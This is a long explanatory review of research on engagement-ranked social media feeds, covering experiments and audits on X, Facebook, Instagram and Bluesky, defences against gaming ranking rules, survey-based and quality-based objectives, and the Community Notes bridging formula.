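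Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested a penalty for changing users' preferences, also in simulation. They scored the recommendations in three ways, with these results for systems trained on the simulated users' true preferences:

| Preferences used to judge the recommendations | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
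|---|---|---|
| Those users had by then | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The system without the penalty looks better when judged by users' current preferences, but it is worse than useless by the other two standards. A platform that only measures how much people like their current feed would therefore choose the system that had changed them most. But whoever sets the penalty must also judge which changes are acceptable, since people's tastes change anyway and a good recommender may introduce someone to jazz.

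Both papers use only simulated users, whose preferences respond to recommendations as the researchers programmed them to. They show that an algorithm could learn to change users' preferences, but not that any platform's algorithm has. The Facebook documents don't show this either, because parties that post more attacks are responding to an incentive, and their readers' tastes may not have changed. To detect a shift in taste on a real service, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different recommenders for months and then offer everyone the same choices.

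### Defences and their costs

Platforms often keep their weights secret, but Hardt and colleagues point out that secrets leak and that outsiders can often infer a rule from its results. The Spanish parties learned from their own engagement figures that attacks worked. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check the system and for honest people to find out what they should improve.

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) formalises an alternative in which the institution publishes a rule that involves chance. In the earlier example, suppose the chance of acceptance rises steadily from 0% at a score of 50 to 100% at 70. Each extra point is then worth 0.05 but costs 0.1 to fake, so nobody fakes. However, a person with an honest 62 now has only a 60% chance of acceptance, and an unqualified person with a 55 has a 25% chance.

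Changing a rule often makes it less worthwhile to learn how to exploit it. Facebook changes its rules often. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) identifies 399 policy announcements by Facebook and its parent company, Meta, between 2016 and 2025. Frequent changes also hurt honest publishers. Topix, a local news site that relied heavily on Facebook, lost 53% of its traffic in the first half of 2018. More than a dozen publishing executives told Hagey and Horwitz that, after years of shifting policies, the 2018 change finally convinced them that they could no longer rely on Facebook for traffic.

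Using signals that are hard to fake addresses the problem more directly. Milli and colleagues note that a system built to resist gaming would give likes little weight, even if they predict quality well. In Hardt and colleagues' spam example, a spammer could easily reword a message, but removing a link to malware would defeat the message's purpose. If faking a point cost 0.2 instead of 0.1, a threshold of 65 would be enough to keep out the unqualified, and the social burden would halve to about 0.06. This only helps if honest people can provide the signal easily. A fee for a verified account, for example, deters someone who needs a thousand accounts but also excludes people who can't afford one.

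Checks can make faking less worthwhile without burdening honest people. If an audit catches half of all fakes, faking is worth 0.5 on average, so only people less than 5 points below the threshold of 60 will try it. The person with an honest 62 doesn't have to do anything extra, but the institution has to pay for the audits and will sometimes accuse the wrong person.

Repeated assessment can also favour real improvement. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes a model by Harris and colleagues in which improvements last from one round to the next and faking does not. If faking 5 points takes 0.5 units of effort each year and learning enough to earn them takes 1.2 units once, a person who expects three or more assessments is better off learning. A feed could similarly give more weight to an author's record over a year than to how a single post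 does in its first hour, although new authors would then find it harder to reach anyone.

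## Testing whether an engagement-ranked feed serves its users

Models and leaked memos show how a feed ranked on engagement might fail its users, but researchers have to compare a real feed with another one to find out whether it does. Arguments about the results often confuse three claims: that ranking changes what people see, that users dislike the change, and that it affects their beliefs or health. A feed could show much angrier posts than a time-ordered one without bothering its users, or bother them without changing their opinions.

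### How to run the comparison

The simplest test is an audit, which compares the posts that a ranking system picks for a user with those the same user would have seen in time order. The auditor collects both lists at the same moment, mixes the posts together and has someone rate each one, ideally without knowing which list it came from. For any property of a post, such as how angry it is, the effect of the ranking is

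effect = (average in ranked feed − average in time-ordered feed) / standard deviation in time-ordered feed

Suppose that raters score anger from 0 to 4, and that posts average 1.2 in the ranked feed and 1.0 in the time-ordered feed. With a standard deviation of 0.8, the effect is 0.25 standard deviations (SD). If ratings are normally distributed, a random post from the ranked feed would be angrier than a random post from the time-ordered feed 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

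An audit compares a user's ranked feed with a time-ordered one while holding constant whom the user follows, since a feed may be angry simply because the user follows angry people. But time order is not a neutral baseline, because it favours accounts that post often. Users may also follow some accounts only because the ranking once showed them, and authors may write whatever the ranking rewards. The comparison misses these effects because they are present in both feeds. A snapshot also cannot measure how months of reading affect people.

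To measure effects on people, researchers randomly assign them to different feeds. A platform can do this on a huge scale, on phones as well as computers, and with complete records of use. Large samples are needed because effects on attitudes tend to be small. By a standard rule of thumb, an experiment that compares two groups once needs about 16/d² people in each for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations (SD). An effect of 0.1 SD requires 1,600 people per group, and 0.05 SD requires 6,400. But the company decides whether the experiment happens and can change its ranking halfway through. An experiment on a sample of users also can't show what would happen if everyone's feed changed, because publishers will keep writing for the feed that most people have.

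Outsiders can run experiments with browser extensions, which alter a web page after it has loaded. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, used one to hide toxic posts. They didn't need the platforms' permission, and the extension didn't signal to the platforms that it was hiding posts. But extensions don't work in phone apps, only people willing to install them take part, and they need constant maintenance because websites keep changing. They can hide or reorder the posts a platform has already sent, but they can't show users any of the millions it left out.

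Researchers can also pay people to change a setting themselves. In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked and a time-ordered feed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid users to stay on one or the other for about seven weeks. This tests the algorithm as the company built it, but the researchers mostly had to rely on participants' reports that they had kept to the setting.

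### What ranking does to the feed

Strong evidence from several platforms shows that ranking changes what people see. Some of the research teams worked with the companies' help and others without it.

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited Twitter's feed with 806 American users. An extension collected the first ten posts that the ranking had picked for each user, behind an overlay that kept the user from seeing them. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all of these posts, about 20 each, in random order. The main effects of the ranking were:

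| Outcome | Effect of ranking, in SD |
|---|---|
| Anger in the post, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger in the post, political posts | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt, all posts | +0.27 |
| Anger the reader felt, political posts | +0.37 |
| Happiness the reader felt, all posts | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
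| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see posts like it, all posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see posts like it, political posts | −0.18 |

If ratings were normally distributed, a random political post from the ranked feed would have a 70% chance of being angrier than one from the time-ordered feed. Posts in the ranked feed also expressed more sadness (by 0.22 SD) and anxiety (by 0.23 SD). Readers of the ranked posts felt happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The team had predicted that they would feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious, since companies choose rankings that keep users coming back.

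The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, and they got similar results when GPT-4 labelled the posts instead of the readers. Their participants were younger, and more likely to be Democrats, than Twitter users in general. The ranking made both left-leaning and right-leaning users feel worse about their opponents.

Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts that hundreds of users would see on each of X's two settings in the summer of 2023. They classified the accounts behind the posts and the political leaning of the text:

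| | Time-ordered feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative share of political posts | 31.3% | 34.2% |
| Likes on the median post | 40 | 933 |

The fall in news was much larger than the shift towards conservative posts. Both feeds still mostly showed people posts from their own side. For Democrats, the conservative share of political posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3%. X's ranked feed also includes posts by strangers, so these differences come partly from adding posts and partly from reordering them. The political tilt seems to be older than Elon Musk's ownership, because an earlier study found that the ranked feed Twitter introduced in 2016 also favoured right-wing content.

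Switching to a time-ordered feed can make what users see better in some ways and worse in others. Around the 2020 US election, Meta and a group of academics studied more than 20,000 consenting users on each of Facebook and Instagram, and gave some of them a time-ordered feed for three months. Guess and colleagues (2023) found that these users saw more political content and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook.

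Random order has drawbacks too. Kalra (2025) replaced the ranking with random posts in an experiment on 8 million users of a TikTok-like platform in India. Exposure to hateful posts about minorities fell by 27%, but use of the platform fell by 35%. Users with random feeds also shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw, so the algorithm was probably not the only source of demand for them.

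### Values, replies and the quality of news

A feed can also fail to reflect what its users care about. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues surveyed 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and preserving nature. They trained a language model on human ratings to label the values in each post, then worked out which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the ranked "For You" feed.

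For each user, the study compared the order of their own values with the order of the values the algorithm amplified. It used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Posts from the accounts people followed fitted their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. For the values the algorithm amplified, the correlation was −0.15. The algorithm favoured posts about following rules, security and tradition, and gave less exposure to posts about caring for others.

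To look for a reason, the researchers recorded what participants liked, reposted and replied to over the next 24 hours:

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People's likes and reposts fit their values, but their replies barely do. People often reply to argue, yet the ranking weights that X published in 2023 counted replies far more heavily than likes. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a loop, in which a user argues with a post, the algorithm counts the reply as interest, and the feed then shows the user more posts to argue with. Democrats may be more exposed to this loop because posts with Republican values do better on the platform as a whole.

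The misalignment itself is fairly well established, at least for Democrats. A second study, also preregistered, found a correlation of −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. There is much less evidence on replies, which made up only 6.8% (about 65) of the 961 reactions from 149 people. The researchers have not tested the loop experimentally, and they say someone should.

Press coverage has claimed more than the data support. *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news article from Stanford HAI, the university's own institute, says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. But in the paper, the likes and reposts that make up most engagement went to posts that fitted users' values.

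404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes a post replying to the study by Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. He accepted that the system had once favoured replies and shown people more of what made them angry. He wrote that the company had given predicted replies on friends' posts a 15-fold boost the month before his post, and that this had cut rage bait by an "order of magnitude". He gave no data, and the study's feeds date from 2024, so neither his post nor the study establishes how the current system behaves.

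News quality raises a similar problem with the signals a ranking learns from. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, analysed more than 10 million posts on seven platforms. They compared posts by the same user, because people who share links to low-quality outlets may have more followers, which would make a comparison across users misleading. A user's links to lower-quality news consistently got more engagement than the same user's links to better news. This held even on left-leaning platforms, although people shared more low-quality news on right-leaning ones.

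A system that learns from engagement could therefore learn to promote worse news. But the study measured how people reacted to posts, not which posts a ranking chose, and the two are hard to separate on a ranked platform because promoted posts collect more reactions. The Facebook results are a reason not to assume that ranking promotes worse news, since the ranked feed contained less content from untrustworthy sources than the time-ordered one.

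### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested whether hostile posts keep people on a service, which none of these audits shows, by hiding such posts. In July 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements that did not mention toxicity. For two weeks a browser extension only recorded what participants did. For the next six weeks it also hid toxic text, usually within half a second, on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for 391 of them.

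A classifier estimated what share of people would call each post toxic. The researchers' January 2025 draft gives the cut-off for hiding as 0.3, or three people in ten. One researcher's summary for ProMarket, *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), gives it as 0.2. The extension hid 7% of posts and comments and reduced the average toxicity of what participants saw by 73%. The platforms kept sending both groups equally toxic posts, so their algorithms apparently had not adapted.

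By the rule of thumb for a single comparison, 742 people would be enough to detect only effects of about 0.2 SD. The researchers could detect smaller ones because they had also observed everyone beforehand:

effect = (change in the group with hiding) − (change in the other group)

In an invented example, daily time on Facebook falls from 14.5 to 12.7 minutes in the group with hiding and from 14 to 13.5 minutes in the group without it. The effect is the difference between the two changes, −1.8 − (−0.5) = −1.3 minutes. This calculation removes lasting differences between people and anything that affects both groups equally, such as a quiet week for news.

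Actual time on Facebook also fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%. Participants saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. An index of nine kinds of engagement across the three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Participants spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly social media such as Reddit. Their own posts and comments became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter, even though the extension never hid anything they wrote.

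This is good evidence that toxic posts raise engagement, at least among people who mostly use these services on a computer. The extra engagement gives a company a financial reason to tolerate such posts, although the sums were small. The researchers estimate that Facebook and Twitter together lost $440 in advertising revenue across all participants over the six weeks.

The fall in use does not show whether hiding the posts made people better or worse off, so the researchers ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments, though clicking earned them nothing. The researchers then asked how much money participants would want for reading similar posts in a later task. Participants seemed to want more for a hateful post than a neutral one, although the evidence was only suggestive. Profanity did not significantly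 change the amount they wanted, and they found a profane post more entertaining than a milder version of it. A filter that treats hatred and swearing alike may therefore remove some posts that people enjoy.

### Do users dislike what the ranking selects?

The evidence on whether an engagement-ranked feed serves its users is mixed and depends on the kind of post. In the Twitter audit, Milli and colleagues asked users about each post, "do you want to be shown tweets like [@author-handle]'s tweet?" Users slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, by 0.06 SD, but they preferred the political posts from the time-ordered feed, by 0.18 SD. The ranking presumably does better on other subjects.

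Participants in this audit preferred the ranked feed overall, but by a surprisingly small margin, given that people in Twitter's own experiments spent more time on the service when it ranked their posts. Some of that extra time may reflect impulse, as in the chips model, but the audit did not measure impulse. Participants may also have grown tired of rating 20 posts, or have answered as they thought they should.

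The researchers used the same answers to simulate a feed that ranks by stated preference. They gave a post 1 point for a "yes", 0 for indifference and −1 for a "no", then took each user's ten highest-scoring posts, breaking ties at random. Users were bound to prefer this feed because it was built from their own answers, so the other outcomes are more informative. Compared with Twitter's ranking, the simulated feed had less partisan posts, and both the posts and the readers' emotions were happier and less angry, sad and anxious.

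The simulated feed was also less hostile, because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. Partisanship fell mainly because the feed showed fewer posts from political opponents. Compared with Twitter's ranking, the simulated feed did not significantly change how readers felt about either side. A feed that gave people what they asked for could therefore be more pleasant but also more one-sided.

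This may be specific to politics. Agan and colleagues found that ranking Facebook posts by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group, while ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. People may favour their own race or religion partly on impulse, but still favour their own party when they reflect.

The simulation also drew on only about 20 posts per user, half of which came from the engagement ranking. A larger pool might have contained civil posts by political opponents that users would have welcomed. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of posts without hostility to a political out-group, they greatly reduced the number of hostile posts without showing people more posts from their own side.

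### Effects on beliefs and health

The evidence that ranking changes beliefs is weaker and partly contradictory. In the 2020 experiments, three months of a time-ordered feed substantially changed the political content users saw but did not detectably change their political attitudes or polarisation. Other large experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which removed political advertisements, reduced reshares or showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources, also found no detectable effect on political attitudes.

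These results deserve considerable weight because the researchers assigned people at random, the samples were large enough to detect small effects, and the new feeds changed what people saw. Removing ranking for three months made no measurable difference to polarisation, which counts against the view that ranking quickly polarises users.

Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election to reduce the spread of misinformation, and Bagchi and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 that these measures left the ranked feed with less misinformation than usual during the experiment. If so, the finding that a time-ordered feed contains more from untrustworthy sources might not hold in an ordinary year, and the experiment may have missed effects that the usual ranking has on beliefs. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair for the feed Meta was running at the time, because both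 groups lived through the same election, but it can't show how the usual algorithm would have compared.

Gauthier and colleagues offer another explanation, which would apply even if the timing had been perfect. The Meta experiment only switched the algorithm off. On X, the researchers could also switch it on, because 24% of their 4,965 participants were using the time-ordered feed at the start. They randomly assigned everyone to one of the two settings and surveyed them again after about seven weeks:

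| Effect, in SD | Switching ranking on | Switching ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| More conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and polarisation | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

In the group that switched ranking on, 25% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the time-ordered feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president.

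Whom people follow probably helps explain the lack of a reverse effect. Among users who shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched ranking on followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. Even the time-ordered feeds of those who switched then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. People who turn the ranking off still follow the accounts it led them to, so much of its influence remains. Audits that use a time-ordered baseline will miss this influence too.

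These results warrant caution. People who had chosen the time-ordered feed were slightly older, more educated and keener on news, and may react differently to an algorithm. Adjusting for such characteristics did not change the results, but the groups could still differ in unmeasured ways. The shift in opinion appeared mainly among Republicans and Independents. The two groups that show the effect of switching ranking on had only about 600 people each. By the rule of thumb, a comparison of that size can reliably detect effects as small as 0.16 SD. Using information from the first survey makes smaller effects detectable, but 0.12 SD is still near the limit, so a larger replication would be valuable.

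In both experiments, switching a ranked feed off had little effect on political views, and switching between feeds had no detectable effect on polarisation. Other changes to a feed may still affect polarisation. Beckwith reports in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes* that reordering hostile political posts on X shifted feelings towards the other party within days. Milli and colleagues also found that ranked posts made readers feel worse about their opponents, but they asked readers immediately after each post, and the feeling may not last.

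Studies have found larger effects when people leave a service altogether. People who gave up Facebook for a study in 2018 became less polarised. In a similar study in 2020, those who gave it up reported fewer votes for Trump, although the result missed the significance threshold that the researchers had set in advance. As in the studies of quitting and happiness, something other than the ranking may have caused these effects.

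The evidence about ranking itself is weakest for health. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the algorithm on or off had no significant effect on subjective well-being. Their participants averaged about 50 years old and the experiment lasted seven weeks, so it is poor evidence about teenagers or years of use.

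## Changing what a feed is optimised for

A company whose feed serves users badly can keep most of its software and change the objective function. The easiest change is to reweight the actions the system already predicts. Predicting survey answers or scoring quality takes more work, because someone has to collect the answers or decide what quality means. Rewarding posts that opponents agree on also requires data on who usually disagrees with whom. Experiments on long-term effects can take years.

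### Letting a rare signal set the weights

Twitter gave users a "See less often" button for notifications about posts. People seldom use such buttons, but a press is hard to read as anything except dislike. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, used this button to work out what other actions say about value. They call it an anchor, and assume that nobody presses it for a post they value. For posts on which users took some action b, it follows that

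share not valued = (share of all these posts that get a press) / (share of the unvalued ones that get a press)

In an invented example, users press the button on 1.4% of the posts they click on and on 2% of all unwanted posts. If the designer assumes that the 2% rate also applies to unwanted posts that users have clicked on, the designer will conclude that 70% of clicked posts were unwanted and that a click is a bad sign. But people often click to find out whether they want a post, so they may press the button on a higher share of unwanted posts after clicking. If that share is 4%, only 35% of clicked posts were unwanted, and a click is a good sign.

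The researchers met this problem when they fitted their model to three days of data from millions of users. They initially assumed a probability of 0.5 that a user values a post. When the model ignored the relationship between clicking and pressing the button, the estimated probability that a user valued the post after a click was 0.32. Including the relationship raised it to 0.65. In the corrected model, the probability was 0.84 after following a link in the post, 0.93 after a reply, and higher still after a retweet.

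Likes, which the paper calls favourites, also scored above 0.84, so a reply was worth at most about 1.1 likes. In the earlier example, post B overtakes post A only if a comment is worth more than 1.25 likes, so a designer who used these probabilities as weights would rank A first.

The model can also learn from combinations of actions, which a weighted sum can't do. A long stay in the app was strong evidence of value (0.91) when the notification had brought the user there from the phone's home screen, but much weaker evidence (0.64) when the user was already in the app. The company can refit the model as habits change, for example after videos start to play automatically and watching one becomes weaker evidence of value.

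The method depends on strong assumptions, because nobody can observe how often people press the button on posts they don't value. Milli and colleagues estimated the quantities they needed by comparing notifications sent at random with ones chosen by an algorithm, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the algorithm's. They checked that the results were plausible but reported no live trial of a ranking based on them. The high figure for replies is also doubtful, since Epstein and colleagues found that replies on X barely reflect users' values. Someone who enjoys arguing, or is too annoyed to look for the button, will reply without pressing it, and the model will treat the reply as a sign of value.

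### Predicting what people would say

YouTube has twice changed what it optimises for. In 2012 it moved from maximising clicks to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the company reported that clicks fell at first but more users kept coming back in the long run. YouTube later added viewer satisfaction. It asks a sample of viewers what they thought of a video, then trains a model on their answers to predict what everyone else would have said. A 2019 paper describes how these predictions enter the ranking.

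In the earlier example, post A scored 0.40 and post B scored 0.95 when comments had a weight of 15. Suppose that the user would call A worthwhile with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.3. Adding a survey term with weight s gives

score of A = 0.40 + 0.6s

score of B = 0.95 + 0.3s

| Weight on the survey term | Score of A | Score of B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.95 | B |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.25 | B |
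| 2 | 1.60 | 1.55 | A |
| 3 | 2.20 | 1.85 | A |

A ranks higher once s exceeds 0.55/0.3, or about 1.83. A small survey term may therefore leave the ranking unchanged, and a company that says it uses surveys may still rank its feed mainly by engagement.

The example also assumes that the predictions are accurate. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's answers. A model that barely distinguishes the posts might predict 0.48 for A and 0.42 for B. The weight would then have to exceed 9.2 to put A first, and a weight that large would also magnify the model's mistakes on other posts. Several platforms found that the same model worked better for some subjects or users than for others, so they may need extra survey answers where it works less well.

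Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. According to Cunningham and colleagues, people asked whether a post angers them often answer quite differently from people asked whether it would anger others. On five-point scales, most people choose 4 or 5, which may be why one YouTube survey offered mostly positive options: "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

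There is some evidence that ranking by predicted survey answers improves a feed. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicted answers to a "worth your time" question, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues found no clear public evidence of this. Five of the seven platforms at their workshop were already predicting survey answers. Across the industry, however, the use of surveys in ranking is "far from pervasive", according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, a commentary based partly on conversations with platform designers. Surveys take effort to write, produce noisy answers and interrupt people. The dating app Hinge reduces the annoyance by asking users how a date went, a question they may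 want to answer.

### Scoring the content itself

A post's quality score is the same for every viewer. Google pays people to rate search results against written guidelines, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice". Facebook has used a measure called click gap, which draws on how much traffic a website gets from outside Facebook. A site that gets almost all its visitors from Facebook may be exploiting the feed.

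Showing people less low-quality material can reduce engagement at first but increase it later. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook did the opposite, removing several quality terms from some users' rankings, including those that penalised clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. In both cases, a launch test of one or two weeks would have made the worse feed look better.

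These results concern material that disappoints people after they click. Political hostility is a harder case, because people may go on reacting to it for years. Piccardi and colleagues tested a score for hostility in the trial on X that Beckwith described, and published the results in *Science* in 2025. For ten days during the 2024 US election campaign, a browser extension reordered the feeds of 1,256 volunteers. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved these posts down in some feeds and up in others. Volunteers who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt colder by a similar amount.

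The shift is small, and ten days is too short to show whether it lasts. It is still notable because three months of a time-ordered feed had no detectable effect on polarisation in Meta's 2020 experiments. A time-ordered feed changes many things at once, some for the worse, whereas this trial changed only the position of hostile posts.

A second trial replaced the whole ranking. It ran on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, so the researchers did not have to work around a company's algorithm. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports the results, which William Brady and his co-authors published in *Nature*. The researchers randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted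 engagement and another by time. The third, which the team calls "diversified extremity", gave less prominence to people who post a lot and to posts likely to be toxic, and more to constructive dialogue.

Compared with a chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party and underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. The diversified feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed, and its users judged other people's standards more accurately. After the election, they reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

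The trial is good evidence that a feed can be less hostile without being less enjoyable. However, the time-ordered feed also exposed people to less contentious material and gave them a positive experience, so it is less clear that the new formula is better than simply removing the ranking. The engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared compared with the other two. Time spent on a feed matters more to a company that sells advertising than enjoyment or reactions do. Bluesky's users also lean left, and many may have joined to get away from feeds like the engagement one.

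### Rewarding agreement between opponents

Scoring quality requires someone to define it. Bridging-based ranking avoids this by rewarding items that appeal to people who usually disagree with each other. The largest working example is Community Notes, which X launched as Birdwatch in 2021. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not. X then uses a formula to choose which notes to show everyone.

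Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, a paper by Twitter staff, explain the formula. It predicts the rating r that user u gives to note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

predicted r = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and iᵤ is how lenient this rater is. The rater's viewpoint is fᵤ and the note's is fₙ. When both have the same sign, their product is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The software estimates the viewpoints by finding the values that best explain the pattern of ratings, without any data on which party people support. The remaining term, iₙ, is the helpfulness that viewpoint and leniency can't explain, and it alone determines the outcome. In the 2022 version, X displayed a note if iₙ was at least 0.40 and labelled it unhelpful if iₙ was −0.08 or less. Notes in between needed more ratings.

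The software picks the values that minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values. The penalty for each rating is

0.15 × (μ² + iᵤ² + iₙ²) + 0.03 × (fᵤ² + fₙ²)

Helpfulness costs five times as much as viewpoint, so the software explains ratings by viewpoint wherever it can. Suppose that the raters' viewpoints are already known to be +1 or −1 and that μ + iᵤ is 0.2 for all of them. If ten raters from the same side all call a note helpful, there is 0.8 left to explain. The cheapest solution makes fₙ five times as large as iₙ, which gives iₙ = 0.8/6.15 = 0.13. The same calculation for other sets of ten ratings gives:

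| Ratings | Share helpful | Helpfulness iₙ | Viewpoint fₙ | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten from one side, all helpful | 100% | 0.13 | 0.65 | No |
| Five from each side, with only one side finding it helpful | 50% | 0.26 | 0.49 | No |
| Five from each side, four helpful on each | 80% | 0.52 | 0 | Yes |
| Nine from one side and one from the other, all helpful | 100% | 0.57 | 0.18 | Yes |

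A note with 80% approval can therefore beat one with 100%. But when few people from one side have voted, a single rater can decide the outcome. In the last row, if the lone rater from the other side had called the note unhelpful, iₙ would have been 0.24 and the note would have stayed hidden. To reduce this risk, X's 2022 version ran the calculation twice and dropped raters from the second run if fewer than 66% of their early ratings had matched the provisional results. This and similar filters removed about half of all raters, presumably including some who were right to disagree.

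The first evidence came from surveys of Twitter users. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by this kind of formula were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading claim than people who saw no note. People who saw notes chosen simply by a majority of at least 84% were 22% less likely to agree. In a later survey testing the final formula, the reduction in agreement was 26%, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans.

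Notes also slow the spread of a post, but they appear late. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) gives a median wait of 15.3 hours for a post's first helpful note. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites an estimate of 18.1 hours. It also cites an average of 6.25 hours for a post to receive half of its reposts. If the number of reposts still to come halves every 6.25 hours, 13% to 18% of them remain when the note appears. An earlier study found that reposts fall by 46% after a note is attached, so the note would prevent only about 6% to 8% of all reposts.

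Most Community Notes never appear on X. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) covers 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 10.0% of them, and 30.2% of those later disappeared as more ratings came in, so only about 7% of all the notes stayed up. The share of notes that raters found helpful has broadly declined since May 2024, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports that 87.9% of health notes never received enough votes for a verdict.

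X has tried to increase the supply of notes by letting AI systems write them, while people still rate them. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that the number of helpful notes per day rose by 86% in the year after this began in September 2025. In June 2026 the company's own AI writer produced 52% of helpful notes while using 22% of all ratings. It saves raters' time by skipping posts that are unlikely to get a helpful note and by deleting its notes if their early ratings are poor. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, it was first 60% of the time. These figures come from the company, and its researchers did not compare writers on the same mix of posts.

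Reusing notes can also save time. Arora and colleagues took 340 claims that had received helpful notes on X and found 140 of them repeated on Bluesky. For nearly half of the matching Bluesky posts, the note already existed when the post appeared. Their automatic matching system would cost about $151 per million posts, but 27% of the matches it made in a test were wrong, and a wrong match could put a correction under a post that doesn't contain the claim.

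Community Notes uses its calculation to decide whether a note appears, but a feed could use the same calculation to rank posts, with likes in place of helpful ratings. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments that attracted a politically mixed audience tended to be much higher quality than those that attracted only one side. Sparkable, a small non-profit network, already gives more visibility to posts rated highly by people who have previously disagreed on other topics.

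A bridging feed would have its own bias. It would hold back a well-founded post that most of one party resents, just as a true note stays hidden when one side refuses to accept it (second row of the table). The result also depends on which disagreement the software measures. X still places raters on a single line, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), so agreement across that line may hide a split between, for example, countries or age groups.

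### Waiting for the long-run result

YouTube and Facebook discovered the delayed effects of poor content only because they kept a holdout group of users who did not get the changes for months or years. Such a group can reveal benefits that a short test would miss. For example, sending fewer annoying notifications may reduce use this week but keep people on the service next year.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that a platform may run thousands of short tests a year, but that most platforms have no holdout lasting longer than three months. Users in a holdout go without every improvement while it lasts, and a small service may not have enough users to spare.

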